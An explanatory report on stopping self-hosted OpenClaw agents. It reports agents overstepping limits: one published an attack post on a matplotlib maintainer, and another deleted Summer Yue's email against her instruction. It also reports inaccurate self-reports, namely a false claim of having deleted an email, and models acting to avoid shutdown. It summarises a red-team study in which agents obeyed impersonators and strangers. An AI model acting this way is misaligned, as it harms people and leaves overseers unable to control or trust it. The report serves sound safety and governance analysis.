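# AI agents that people run on their own computers, and the limits of shutting them down

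## What a self-hosted agent is, and what shutting it down could mean

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model only produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and returns the results to the model, which produces the next step. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run agents on their own servers and can stop them there. A self-hosted agent's controlling software runs on a computer that its user owns or rents. The model may run on a company's servers, which the software reaches over the internet, or on the same computer.

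An agent framework is software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, a memory, a schedule and accounts. The person or organisation that sets an agent up is its operator. The best-known framework for self-hosted agents is OpenClaw, which anyone can download for free. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shortly afterwards, in February 2026, he argued that no central actor could switch these agents off. Whether he was right depends on who controls each part of such an agent, and the parts are easiest to see by following a task through them.

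### The path of a task

Most tasks begin as a chat message that the operator sends to the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal or Discord. OpenClaw receives each service's messages through a small program called a channel adapter. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the adapter converts every message into one common format, with the sender, the text, any attachments and some data about the channel, and voice notes become text before they reach the model. The operator can also limit whose messages get through, which OpenClaw's documentation strongly recommends for WhatsApp.

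The adapter passes the message to the gateway, a program that runs all the time on the operator's computer and connects all the other parts. The gateway assigns the message to a session, which is a stored conversation with its own history. It processes each session's messages one at a time, since two turns running at once could corrupt the record or produce conflicting actions. Each gateway has one agent process, and the transcripts are stored as files on the same disk. The gateway is the first place to look when trying to stop a particular agent, because if its process ends, nothing remains to pass messages to the model or carry out its responses.

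The computer that hosts an agent can be a cheap, low-powered device in someone's home, as long as the model runs elsewhere. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Apple's Mac Mini sold out as hobbyists looked for separate machines to run agents on day and night. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted press reports that people were running OpenClaw on the Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card.

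Events other than chat messages can also trigger an agent. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* explains that no mind reasons in the background between tasks. If an agent seems to have had an idea at three in the morning, usually a timer, a schedule or a webhook (a signal that another website sends when something happens there) created an event, and the agent ran an ordinary turn in response. A failed call to the model ends one turn but does not shut the agent down, because the schedule stays on the disk and the next event will start another turn while the gateway is running.

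Before calling the model, the gateway builds the prompt. At the start of a new session, OpenClaw copies several text files from a folder called the workspace into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions and memory, SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, boundaries and tone, and USER.md holds a profile of the user. Both the operator and the agent can edit these files. Shambaugh's second post about the attack, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened*, quotes the default SOUL.md, which includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." He thought it possible that an agent that started out as a helpful coding specialist had rewritten its own personality to be more combative.

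A rule in one of these files is a weak form of control. *Core Concepts*, a third-party guide from ClawDocs, gives the example of a line in SOUL.md that forbids purchases without approval. The model will usually follow the line, but only OpenClaw's approval settings and its tool policy, which limits the tools an agent may use, can enforce it. Because the agent can write to its own workspace, an outsider may also be able to change the files through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The same guide reports that OpenClaw no longer reads another file, HEARTBEAT.md, which held the standing instructions for turns started by a timer, and that a repair command migrates old copies. Many descriptions of OpenClaw still mention HEARTBEAT.md, but OpenClaw's own list of the files that go into the prompt does not include it.

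The agent sends the finished prompt to a model. If the model is commercial, the request goes over the internet to the company that runs it, called the model provider, with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer. With local inference, the model runs on the operator's own hardware and no provider is involved. This requires an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenClaw's settings identify a model by provider and name, so an operator can move an agent to another company's model by changing one setting.

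Sometimes an agent switches providers without its operator doing anything. If the settings name a model but no provider, and the default provider has dropped the default model, OpenClaw uses the first provider and model that the operator has configured. Other operators switch on purpose. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh later said that it had used several models from several providers, so that no single company had the full picture of what it was doing. Shambaugh summarised the operator's statement in a post, and Longterm Wiki keeps a copy.

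The model returns either a reply for the user or a request to use a tool. The core tools read, write and edit files and execute commands, which covers most of what a person can do at a keyboard. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a writer sent his agent some voice memos and asked for transcripts. Nobody had given the agent a transcription tool, so it downloaded transcription software from the code-sharing site GitHub, installed it, transcribed the memos and saved the text in a document on his desktop. Operators can add abilities through skills, which are packages consisting mostly of written instructions for a particular task. The law firm Baker Botts counted thousands of skills on ClawHub, the project's central repository, in *What Is OpenClaw and Why Should You Care*.

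After each tool finishes, its result goes back to the model and the loop continues. An ordinary message sent during a run does not interrupt it. In the setting that OpenClaw calls "steer", the message enters the run after the tools already called have finished and before the next call to the model. In other settings, it waits until the whole turn ends. A correction sent this way may therefore come too late to stop the action that prompted it. However, OpenClaw treats a message containing only the word "stop" as an order to abort the current run.

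The agent needs accounts, such as an email address, a GitHub login or a messaging profile, to act on anything outside the computer. Some operators let it use their own accounts. The operator in Shambaugh's case gave the agent separate ones and ran it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept the operator's personal data out of reach. The requests a website receives come from an account and don't directly reveal the gateway, the model or the person who set them up.

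### OpenClaw's history and size

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, after an assistant of his whose name came from Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic complained about the trademark, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January. He disliked the sound of that name and changed it to OpenClaw three days later. On 14 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. Chinese developers meanwhile adapted the software to the DeepSeek models, and Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August, with faster installation and a redesigned interface.

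The project grew very quickly, but it is hard to say how many agents run on it. Its GitHub page had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on 2 March 2026, and 373,000 stars by May. A star is roughly a bookmark, and a fork is an independent copy of the code, which its owner may change, distribute or never open again. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that more than 1.5 million agents had registered within a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January. But one operator can register many agents, and a registration stays in the database after the agent stops. *Agents Unleashed* put the number of installations in the millions within days of the project's sudden fame in late January. Even if that is right, an installation may last only an afternoon, and one person may install the software several times.

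The closest figure to a count of machines in use comes from *OpenClaw*, a blog post by Galileo, which sells software for AI developers. It reports that researchers found over 135,000 instances open to the public internet, many of which required no password. The count leaves out gateways hidden behind a home router or firewall, and it doesn't show how many of the instances were active. I'm inclined to treat it as a rough lower bound for early 2026 and not to set an upper bound.

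Operators may need accounts with model providers and websites, but they don't have to register an agent anywhere else for it to receive messages and act on them. So nobody has a full list of agents that could be used to confirm that every one had stopped.

### Shambaugh's claim and four meanings of "shut down"

In his first Shamblog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described people who give agents a personality and then let them run on their computers and across the internet with "free rein and little oversight". He claimed that no central actor can switch these agents off. In the follow-up post, he also claimed that one person can now use agents to harass others with "zero traceability".

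Either of these claims could be true without the other. If police or websites could trace every operator, outsiders could have agents stopped one at a time, even without a central switch. And if operators were untraceable but all their agents depended on one company's model, that company could still cut them all off at once. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on agents outside anyone's control, similarly distinguishes agents on a company's machines, which the company can shut off, from "sovereign" agents, which have no single off switch.

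What the claim rules out also depends on what "shut down" means. In the modest sense, it means stopping one agent so that its gateway stops running and does not restart. The operator or whoever controls the computer can do this at any time. Anyone else has to reach one of them or settle for taking away something the agent needs.

Stopping all of one operator's agents can be hard because they may have nothing in common except that person. They may run on different machines, under different account names and with different models. A provider that sees ten agents using one API key can cut off all ten by cancelling the key. But if the operator uses several providers, each one sees only the agents that use its service.

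A stop can also cover every agent that uses a particular model. This is technically simple for a commercial model, because every request passes through the provider's servers. However, blocking those requests leaves the gateways running, and an agent with a fallback model, used when the first is unavailable, may carry on within seconds. Requests to an open-weight model that people run at home don't pass through a central server where they could be blocked.

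In the most demanding sense, shutting down self-hosted agents means stopping every one of them, whatever its model or framework, including those whose operators want to keep them. Shambaugh's claim is strongest in this sense, but it does not follow that no one can stop a particular agent that harasses somebody.

The table lists the control points, the places in the chain where some party can stop or limit an agent. It assumes that the party at each point is willing to act and acts alone.

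| Control point | Who holds it | What the holder can do | Which shutdowns it could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person or organisation that set up the agent | End the gateway process, delete the schedule, cancel keys and passwords | One agent; all of that operator's agents |
| Computer | The operator at home; a hosting company for a rented machine | Cut the power or the connection, suspend the rented machine | One agent; all of one operator's agents if they share a machine or a host |
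| Commercial model | The model provider | Cancel an API key, refuse certain traffic, withdraw a model | All agents on that model, until they switch; one agent or one operator's agents if they have no other model |
| Open-weight model | The publisher of the weights, and everyone with a copy | Stop offering the download | None of the four for copies already on people's computers |
| Framework code | The OpenClaw Foundation, GitHub, and everyone with a copy | Withdraw the code, or release a version with new limits | None directly; it could change those agents whose operators install the new version |
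| Websites and services | The companies that run them | Close an account, block automated visitors | None of the four in full; it could remove one agent, or many, from that service |
| Law | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Order any of the other holders to act, and punish refusal | Whatever the holder under orders could achieve, within the jurisdiction |

No single holder in the table can reach every agent, which seems to support Shambaugh. He was talking about a central actor, though, and several holders acting together could reach more agents than any of them alone. If the main providers all refused an abusive operator's requests on the same day, that operator's agents would need an open-weight model to keep running. How many agents that would stop depends on how many operators have such a model ready, which can't be worked out from stars, registrations or counts of exposed machines.

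## Finding the person who runs an agent

An operator can end an agent's gateway process in seconds, so anyone who wants an agent stopped has good reason to look for its operator first. That search can be hard. In the matplotlib case of February 2026, the agent kept running for six days after it publicly attacked Shambaugh. He did not learn the operator's name in that time, and the operator's eventual statement was anonymous.

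### The six days

The agent used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun and signed itself MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh reprinted part of the operator's statement on The Shamblog. According to the statement, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific open-source software and submit the fixes. The operator told it to set up its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking GitHub for mentions and looking for new projects. It also had to blog about its work so that the operator could read the posts instead of getting messages.

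On the evening of Tuesday 10 February the account began a 59-hour stretch of activity. That night the agent sent matplotlib a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The change replaced one way of combining arrays of numbers with a faster one in three files. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a post on the agent's blog dated 11 February, reports that in the agent's own test the operation took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, a saving of 36%.

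Shambaugh closed the request, saying the task was for human contributors. Matplotlib requires a person who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code, because low-quality AI submissions were straining its volunteers. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners, since the project uses such tasks to teach newcomers. Shambaugh had found the possible performance gain himself, and he explained on The Shamblog that writing up the task took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and too specific to particular machines, so they would have rejected the code whoever had sent it.

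The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work with GitHub's command-line tool and found at least seven accepted changes of the same kind, including one with a smaller saving of 25%. It accused him of hypocrisy in a blog post and attributed his decision to ego and fear of competition. Shambaugh says the post presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the post in a comment under the closed request. By its own account, everything from the submission to the public attack took two hours. *Two Hours of War* also lists next steps, including watching how Shambaugh responded and perhaps appealing to the project's other maintainers.

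During those two hours, only the operator could have prevented the post, and they had arranged things so that they would not see it before it was published. When the agent told them about a comment on its work, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". Matplotlib's maintainers could block the account from their project but had no control over the blog. GitHub hosted both the account and the blog and could have removed either, but only after someone there noticed the post.

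By Thursday 12 February, Shambaugh had described the attack on his own site and asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. The agent had published an apology, but the original post stayed up. Willison (2026) wrote that day that the agent still seemed to be active across a set of open-source projects. GitHub now had good reason to look at the agent's account. Shambaugh later wrote that he had asked GitHub not to delete the account, because he wanted a public record of what had happened. Freezing it would have kept the record and stopped the posts, but the account stayed active.

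The model providers had a harder task, because each would first have had to work out that the agent was running on its model. A GitHub comment doesn't show which company's model produced the text, and this operator kept switching between several providers.

The agent had told its operator about the negative reactions to its post, and the operator says they replied only that it should act more professionally. The long stretch of activity ended on the morning of Friday 13 February, but the agent later resumed submitting code and writing blog posts. The following week Shambaugh quoted one of its comments on The Shamblog. In it, the agent mentioned its operator's advice to stop wasting tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) on arguments with maintainers. It then asked what an operator can do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. The operator could have shut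 it down on any of the six days.

Around 17 February the operator published a statement on the agent's blog calling the project a social experiment. It described the virtual machine, the agent's separate accounts and the switching between model providers. These precautions made the operator harder to find, because the public accounts led back only to the agent. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

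The operator did not explain why they had left the agent running. Shambaugh suspects that once the story spread, they were too interested in the outcome to shut it down. He asked them to do so, and the account stopped posting at about the same time. Outsiders could see only that this one account had stopped, and the same gateway could have kept running under another name.

### What outsiders could work out

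Shambaugh had asked his readers for tools to analyse the account's activity, and Robert Lehmann sent a spreadsheet that showed how to do it. With fuller data, Shambaugh found that the agent had acted at regular intervals day and night and had published its attack eight hours into the 59-hour period. That pattern suggests a program was acting, but it doesn't help much to identify who set the program up. He also plotted the activity by time of day, but many of the agent's actions were replies to other people, so the plot mostly showed when GitHub users in the United States were awake. After the operator's statement, he found a few clues to the operator's location and background, but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt.

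Before that, he had proposed a way to check whether someone who claimed to run the agent really did. The claimant would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would have proved that the claimant controlled the agent while letting them stay anonymous. Such a test rules out impostors, but it does not identify anyone who can be asked to make amends.

Shambaugh compared this with a mistake the news site Ars Technica made in the same week. Its article about the attack contained quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, and the reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to blame for the false quotations, but not for what the agent did. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side.

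### Whether anyone told the agent to attack

Some observers doubted the agent had acted alone. 404 Media called it an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that much of the activity on Moltbook had come from people posing as bots. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do something like this without being told, but that an operator could just as easily prompt it to. A reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier that linked to the story, said nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

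After the operator's statement, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had written and published the attack without instructions or approval, 20% that an operator had directed or approved it, and 5% that a person had done it without an agent. The agent had researched and written posts of about a thousand words faster than anyone could by hand. Its text looked machine-written and used straight apostrophes, whereas the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, as if it came from a word processor. However, the operator was anonymous, nobody could verify their story, and they could have sent the agent messages at any point in the 59 hours. Someone had also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, which gave a possible motive, although Shambaugh thought unrelated opportunists were more likely to have created it.

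Most of the evidence for autonomy suggests that no human was pretending to be the agent. It does much less to rule out an operator who typed one sentence telling the agent to hit back, since the agent would still have done the research and writing at its own speed. The evidence against that possibility is largely the operator's word. Shambaugh notes that the personality file in the operator's statement matched the copy the agent had posted, apart from a few missing lines at the end. But the operator controlled the agent and could post to its blog, so the two copies are not independent.

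The file, SOUL.md, is mild compared with typical attempts to make a model misbehave. It told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God", that it should have strong opinions, and that it should not stand down when it was right. Shambaugh could not tell how much of this the operator had written. A line with "Your" for "You're" looks human, other lines read like a model's work, and the operator did not know when two of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh thought it most likely that the operator wrote several lines and the agent added to them while nobody was watching closely.

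He answers the sceptics that the harm is the same either way. If the operator ordered the attack, one person with a hundred agents could do the same to thousands of people. If not, software attacked a human who stood in its way. That is a fair reply on behalf of the victims, but whether the operator ordered the attack matters to anyone trying to stop an agent. A careless operator may switch it off as soon as a complaint arrives. One who ordered the attack will probably ignore the complaint, so somebody with power over the operator needs to know who they are.

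### What an agent identifier would contain

Experts MIT Technology Review consulted about the case said the means to trace agents to their owners are lacking, according to daily.dev's summary of the article, *Online harassment is entering its AI era*. Agent identifiers are the main proposal for making agents traceable. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and several co-authors have developed the idea in three papers.

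The earliest, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), describes an agent identifier that is attached to selected outputs of an agent, such as a purchase, and is visible to certain parties. The weakest form shows only that some agent was involved. A stronger form is unique to one agent and links each action to the agent's user, its developers and its deployer, meaning whoever puts it into service. An identifier can also come with an agent card, which gives further information about the agent.

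The weak form would have changed nothing in the matplotlib case, because MJ Rathbun already met it. The account presented itself as an OpenClaw agent, and Shambaugh closed its request because it came from an agent. An operator who wanted the code accepted would have done better to say nothing, so a rule that relies on agents declaring themselves gives operators a motive to break it wherever agents are unwelcome.

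The strong form would have helped if somebody had attached it. *Visibility into AI Agents* describes developers and deployers working together on identifiers, which the deployer adds to the outputs. This suits an agent on a company's servers, where the company can add an identifier whether or not the user likes it. With a self-hosted agent, the user and the deployer are usually the same person. MJ Rathbun's operator would have been responsible for adding the identifier.

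Deciding what the identifier should identify is also harder than it looks. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving identifiers to instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session with a model, and making information about each instance available to those who deal with it. It compares this to aircraft identifiers, which can pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to facts about all or some 747s. MJ Rathbun started each session afresh from its files and ran on a changing set of models, so a session identifier would have changed many times in the six days. Somebody investigating the attack would have needed an identifier for the files, the accounts and the operator, which lasted from one session to the next.

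*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) formally defines this distinction. Within one domain, such as a marketplace or a website, an attribute is a unique identifier if every agent has a value for it and no two agents have the same value. An attribute that narrows down the group without singling out one agent is a partial identifier. The paper's example is the model hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from a model's files. Agents running the same release have the same hash. In the matplotlib case a hash would have been even less useful, because it would have changed whenever the operator switched models.

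### Who would issue and check identifiers

Websites can already recognise software that acts for a user. With OAuth, a common standard for delegated access, a site issues a token that lets a program use somebody's account within set limits. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that this is not enough, because a token cannot link what an agent does on one site to what it does on another, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. MJ Rathbun had spent time on Moltbook before the attack, and Shambaugh thought that it might have absorbed some of its personality there. With one identifier for both sites, an investigator could have compared the agent's history on each.

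*Who is the 'I' in AI?* favours decentralised identifiers for this. Software generates them cryptographically, and they are globally unique without a central provider. The agent could have kept the same identifier on GitHub and Moltbook, and its operator could have used it to prove control, much as in Shambaugh's key test. However, nobody has to check who the operator is before an identifier is issued, and an operator who wanted a clean start could generate another.

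An agent's identifier can lead to a person only if somebody keeps a record connecting it to a name. A government registry, the website where the agent acts, or a company the operator already pays could keep that record, and the identifier could include which one to contact. That would have helped in February, when Shambaugh had no way to know which company to approach. The operator presumably paid at least one model provider, which would then have had billing details.

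The record would not have to be public. Chan and his co-authors allow for identifiers visible only to certain parties, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use identifiers to target agents and their users. Shambaugh kept his clues private out of the same worry. If GitHub had held the operator's name, it could have passed on the complaint on 11 February without exposing them to an angry crowd. Whether a provider or website must give the victim a name is a legal question.

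According to the same paper, identifiers could give investigators information about an agent after an incident. They could also let somebody act against that one agent, as an operating system uses process numbers to monitor or restrict a single program. Acting against an agent, though, requires control over something it needs. A website can refuse requests from an agent with an identifier, but putting that identifier on a list does not stop the process on the operator's own computer.

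Thieves can also steal identifiers, and those that depend on certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for digital credentials) share the known weaknesses of that system. If an attack post appeared under a stolen identifier, the complaint would go to an innocent operator. In a case like Shambaugh's, a convincing false lead could be worse than no lead, because the public would be angry at the wrong person.

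Another proposal is to record what the agent was told to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its update on technical safeguards, describes systems in which users set explicit permissions for an agent and keep auditable logs of what it does. Logs could have settled the argument about whether the operator ordered the attack. OpenClaw keeps transcripts, but on the operator's own disk, and the operator could have edited them before publishing. An outsider could trust them only if another party had held a copy from the start. According to the update, all such frameworks are at an early stage, problems with cost, integration and tampering remain, and it is too soon to judge whether the frameworks will be effective or practical at scale.

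### Agents that carry no identifier

Shambaugh called for rules on AI identification, operator liability and ownership tracing, and for a duty on platforms to enforce them. The platforms' duty matters most for tracing, because no company attaches an identifier to a self-hosted agent by default. If a website requires an identifier, the operator has to get one or keep the agent off the site.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that a service which expects only agents could require an identifier before every interaction, but that this would be harder for a service with mixed traffic. GitHub has mixed traffic, and MJ Rathbun used the same command-line tool as human programmers, so without a label its requests would have looked much like theirs. To turn away only agents without an identifier, GitHub would first have to recognise them as agents. To catch those that pass for human, it would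 have to ask its human users for proof too, and many open-source programmers contribute under pseudonyms.

Extending identifiers to all software would avoid the need to tell agents apart from other programs, but the same paper says this could be infeasible because traditional programs do not have them. It suggests instead that identifiers could become part of existing duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Such a duty would reach operators who are willing to comply, and perhaps some who fear a penalty. It might have reached the operator of MJ Rathbun, who openly disclosed that it was an AI agent and eventually answered Shambaugh.

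If the operator had registered the agent and named themselves from the start, a complaint could have reached them on the first day. But by then they already knew from the agent's messages that people were objecting to the post, and they let the agent keep running. Being named might have put more pressure on them, because Shambaugh could have written to them by name and their own reputation would have been at stake.

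## Stopping an agent on the computer it runs on

An operator can try to stop an agent by sending it a stop message, ending the gateway process, canceling its credentials, or cutting the computer's power or network connection, but each of these can leave something running. Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), had to try more than one of them in February 2026, when her OpenClaw agent began deleting her email.

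### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini and was archiving old email from some of her accounts. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she then asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In a reply to a critic on X, quoted by PC Gamer, she said this had made her overconfident.

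The second inbox, her personal one, was large. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and everything the agent reads, including emails, counts towards the limit. When the window fills up, OpenClaw compacts the conversation by replacing older parts with a shorter summary. Yue had given her instruction as an ordinary chat message, so the software compacted it too. Compaction preserved the task but did not reliably preserve the condition attached to it, and the agent started deleting emails.

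OpenClaw guards against this kind of loss by prompting the agent to save important information to its memory files before each compaction (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The model decides what counts as important, though, so an operator can't be sure that it will save a particular instruction.

Yue was watching from her phone. She wrote "do not do that", but the agent carried on. Other messages telling it to stop didn't work either, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. When she asked the agent afterwards what had happened, it acknowledged her original order and said it would make the order a permanent rule. It put the rule in MEMORY.md, a file that compaction doesn't alter.

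Other users pointed out that the word "stop" would have worked. OpenClaw compares each incoming message with a fixed list, and if the whole message matches an entry, the software aborts the run regardless of how the model would interpret the message. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the list previously held only six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. Neither "do not do that" nor "stop please" matched. Yue's messages therefore reached the model as part of the conversation, in a prompt that also contained the task it was already carrying out.

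The public evidence for this is Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer said it was possible that none of it was real. The code supports her main point, since the messages in her screenshots would not have triggered the built-in stop.

OpenClaw (2026) added stop commands such as "please stop" and "do not do that" in version 2026.2.24, whose number matches the day after Yue's post. The current documentation, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, lists twenty English phrases and mentions equivalents in eight other languages. The phrase still has to be the whole message. This keeps the software from aborting a run whenever a message contains the word "stop", but it also means that "stop deleting my email" goes to the model as an ordinary message. Operators who never updated still have the shorter list.

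### What a stop message leaves running

An agent can start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. By default, one session can have up to five sub-agents active at a time, and these can start their own, down to a depth of five. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that the command /stop aborts the work of the session in which the operator sends it, clears its queue and cancels all the sub-agents below it. If any don't stop, the software reports an error with the number that failed.

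Commands that the agent has deliberately started in the background keep running. OpenClaw advises operators to end such a command by asking the agent to kill it, so stopping it depends on the model again. An operator who doubts the agent's answer can check the computer's own list of processes. Sub-agents also keep running if the agent that started them finishes normally or runs out of time, so work may continue even when the chat window shows no activity.

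Scheduled jobs also survive a stop message. The operator has to delete each job or stop the gateway that would start it.

### Services that restart themselves

Ending the gateway process stops the schedule as well as the current task. However, OpenClaw usually runs as a system service, a background program that the operating system starts and supervises. OpenClaw's Mac documentation lists automatic start at login and automatic restart as reasons for this. If an operator kills the process by hand, as Yue did, the operating system may treat this as a crash and restart the gateway.

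The command "openclaw gateway stop" tells the operating system that the stop is deliberate, but its effect may not last. According to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*, on a Mac it removes the service only until the next restart, unless the operator adds the option "--disable". On Linux, which has no such option, the command suspends automatic restarts, but the gateway can still come back at the next login or boot. The operator can prevent that by masking the service, which makes the system refuse to start it. On Windows, the command signals the gateway to finish and exit, and ends its processes by force if an older or unresponsive version doesn't exit.

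An operator can also send a chat message asking OpenClaw to stop the gateway. The reply confirms only that OpenClaw has scheduled the stop. If preparations for the stop fail, the gateway keeps running and returns an error. An operator who is away from the computer should check the service's status before assuming that the agent is off.

Other frameworks have similar arrangements. Hermes, an agent framework from Nous Research, lets one computer hold several separate profiles. In Nous Research's *multi profile gateways*, a service that finds another process already serving its profile keeps retrying and takes over once that process is gone. Killing the process that is visibly doing the work can therefore cause the waiting service to replace it.

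### Credentials, power and network

Revoking credentials suits an operator who is away from the machine, because a credential, unlike a process, can often be cancelled from a phone. In Yue's case, revoking the agent's access to the mailbox should have stopped the deletions whatever state the model was in. Cancelling the API key would also have stopped the model's next step, provided the agent had no fallback model. Neither would have stopped a script already working on local files on the Mac mini.

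The operator also needs to know which credentials the agent has. Shapira and colleagues point out that an OpenClaw installation on a personal machine can, by default, access all the files, credentials and services there. An operator who gave the agent separate accounts only has to cancel those, but one who let it use their own accounts may have to change every password saved on the computer.

Cutting the power immediately stops everything on the machine, including background commands, but the effect can be less lasting than that of a stop command. OpenClaw treats an explicit stop as final, but if a restart or sudden kill interrupts sub-agents, its recovery system resumes them in their old sessions. If the service starts automatically when the power returns, the unfinished work can resume too. Recovery first checks that the operator's authority is still valid, and changing the gateway's own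 access token prevents recovery of work started under the old token.

Disconnecting the network stops an agent that depends on a commercial model, but an agent with a local model can keep working with the files on the computer. Disconnecting also can't recall requests the agent has already sent. GoClaw, another agent framework, has a built-in emergency phrase, and GoClaw's *Panic Stop* lists network calls in progress among its limitations.

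### Agents that obeyed strangers

These methods assume that the operator knows what the agent is doing and that nobody else is giving it orders. *Agents of Chaos* tested these assumptions in early 2026. Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own rented virtual machine. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the researchers' attempts failed.

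The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, unless the requests looked openly suspicious. Two agents ran commands and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them. Another gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the contents of nine that had nothing to do with him.

In one test, a researcher changed his Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent refused him in the channel where he had already been asking suspicious questions, because it noticed that his user ID had not changed. In a new private channel, it had no record of that exchange and accepted the name. It then agreed to shut down, deleted its memory files and reassigned administrative access. An order that goes through the model can therefore stop an agent against its owner's wishes, if the sender is convincing enough.

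Strangers could also set off work that continued for days. A researcher asked one agent to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and monitor it. The agent started two background scripts that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. Another request led two agents to reply to each other's messages for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. One of them also created a scheduled job to keep checking for new messages. An owner who stopped only the tasks they had requested would have missed this work.

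The agents' reports were unreliable. One said that it had deleted a confidential email after wiping its local mail setup, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. When a researcher pressed the same agent to leave the Discord server, it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It answered again whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no tool for ignoring messages.

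The study shows that these failures can happen but does not measure how often they do. The conditions were also unusually permissive, with no restrictions on tools and, for some agents, full administrator rights. Tangermann's *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster* quotes OpenClaw's documentation, which assumes a single trusted operator and warns against having mutually hostile users share one agent. By that standard, these agents should not have been on a shared Discord server. But any agent that reads email or public web pages takes in text from strangers, and some attacks in the study arrived by email. The agents also resisted some attacks, including more than fourteen variations on false claims of special authority.

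### How many products document a way to stop

OpenClaw's documentation covers its stop controls at length, but some commercial agents have no documented stop control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that could act without supervision had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only choices were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. The index relied on public documents and did not test the controls, so some of the 20 agents' controls might also have failed in Yue's situation.

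In practice, a stop seems to be the exception. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. The models found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept. Many of these concerned deepfakes or fraud, so the figure is weak evidence about self-hosted agents. In the agent cases, where a stop might have been possible, the missing element was mostly the technical means to carry it out.

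### Limits outside the agent's process

The rule that Yue's agent saved afterwards is no stronger than a line in SOUL.md, so a firmer limit has to be enforced by separate software that the agent cannot change. Perez also cites controlled tests in which some models acted to avoid a shutdown, which is another reason to keep the controls out of the model's reach.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can touch. Staufer and colleagues found sandboxing or similar isolation documented for only nine of the 30 agents they studied. NVIDIA, the chip maker, offers a free sandbox for agents, OpenShell, which can run OpenClaw without changes to OpenClaw's code. OpenShell checks each action against a policy covering files, network connections and programs, and refuses any the policy doesn't permit. An agent that runs into a limit can propose a change to the policy, which the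 developer can approve or reject. The policy can change while the agent is running, and OpenShell logs every action it allows or refuses.

If Yue had used an OpenShell policy that let the agent read the inbox but not delete from it, OpenShell would have refused the deletions whether or not the model still remembered her instruction after compaction. This assumes she had written the policy narrowly enough, and it relies on NVIDIA's description of how well its own product works.

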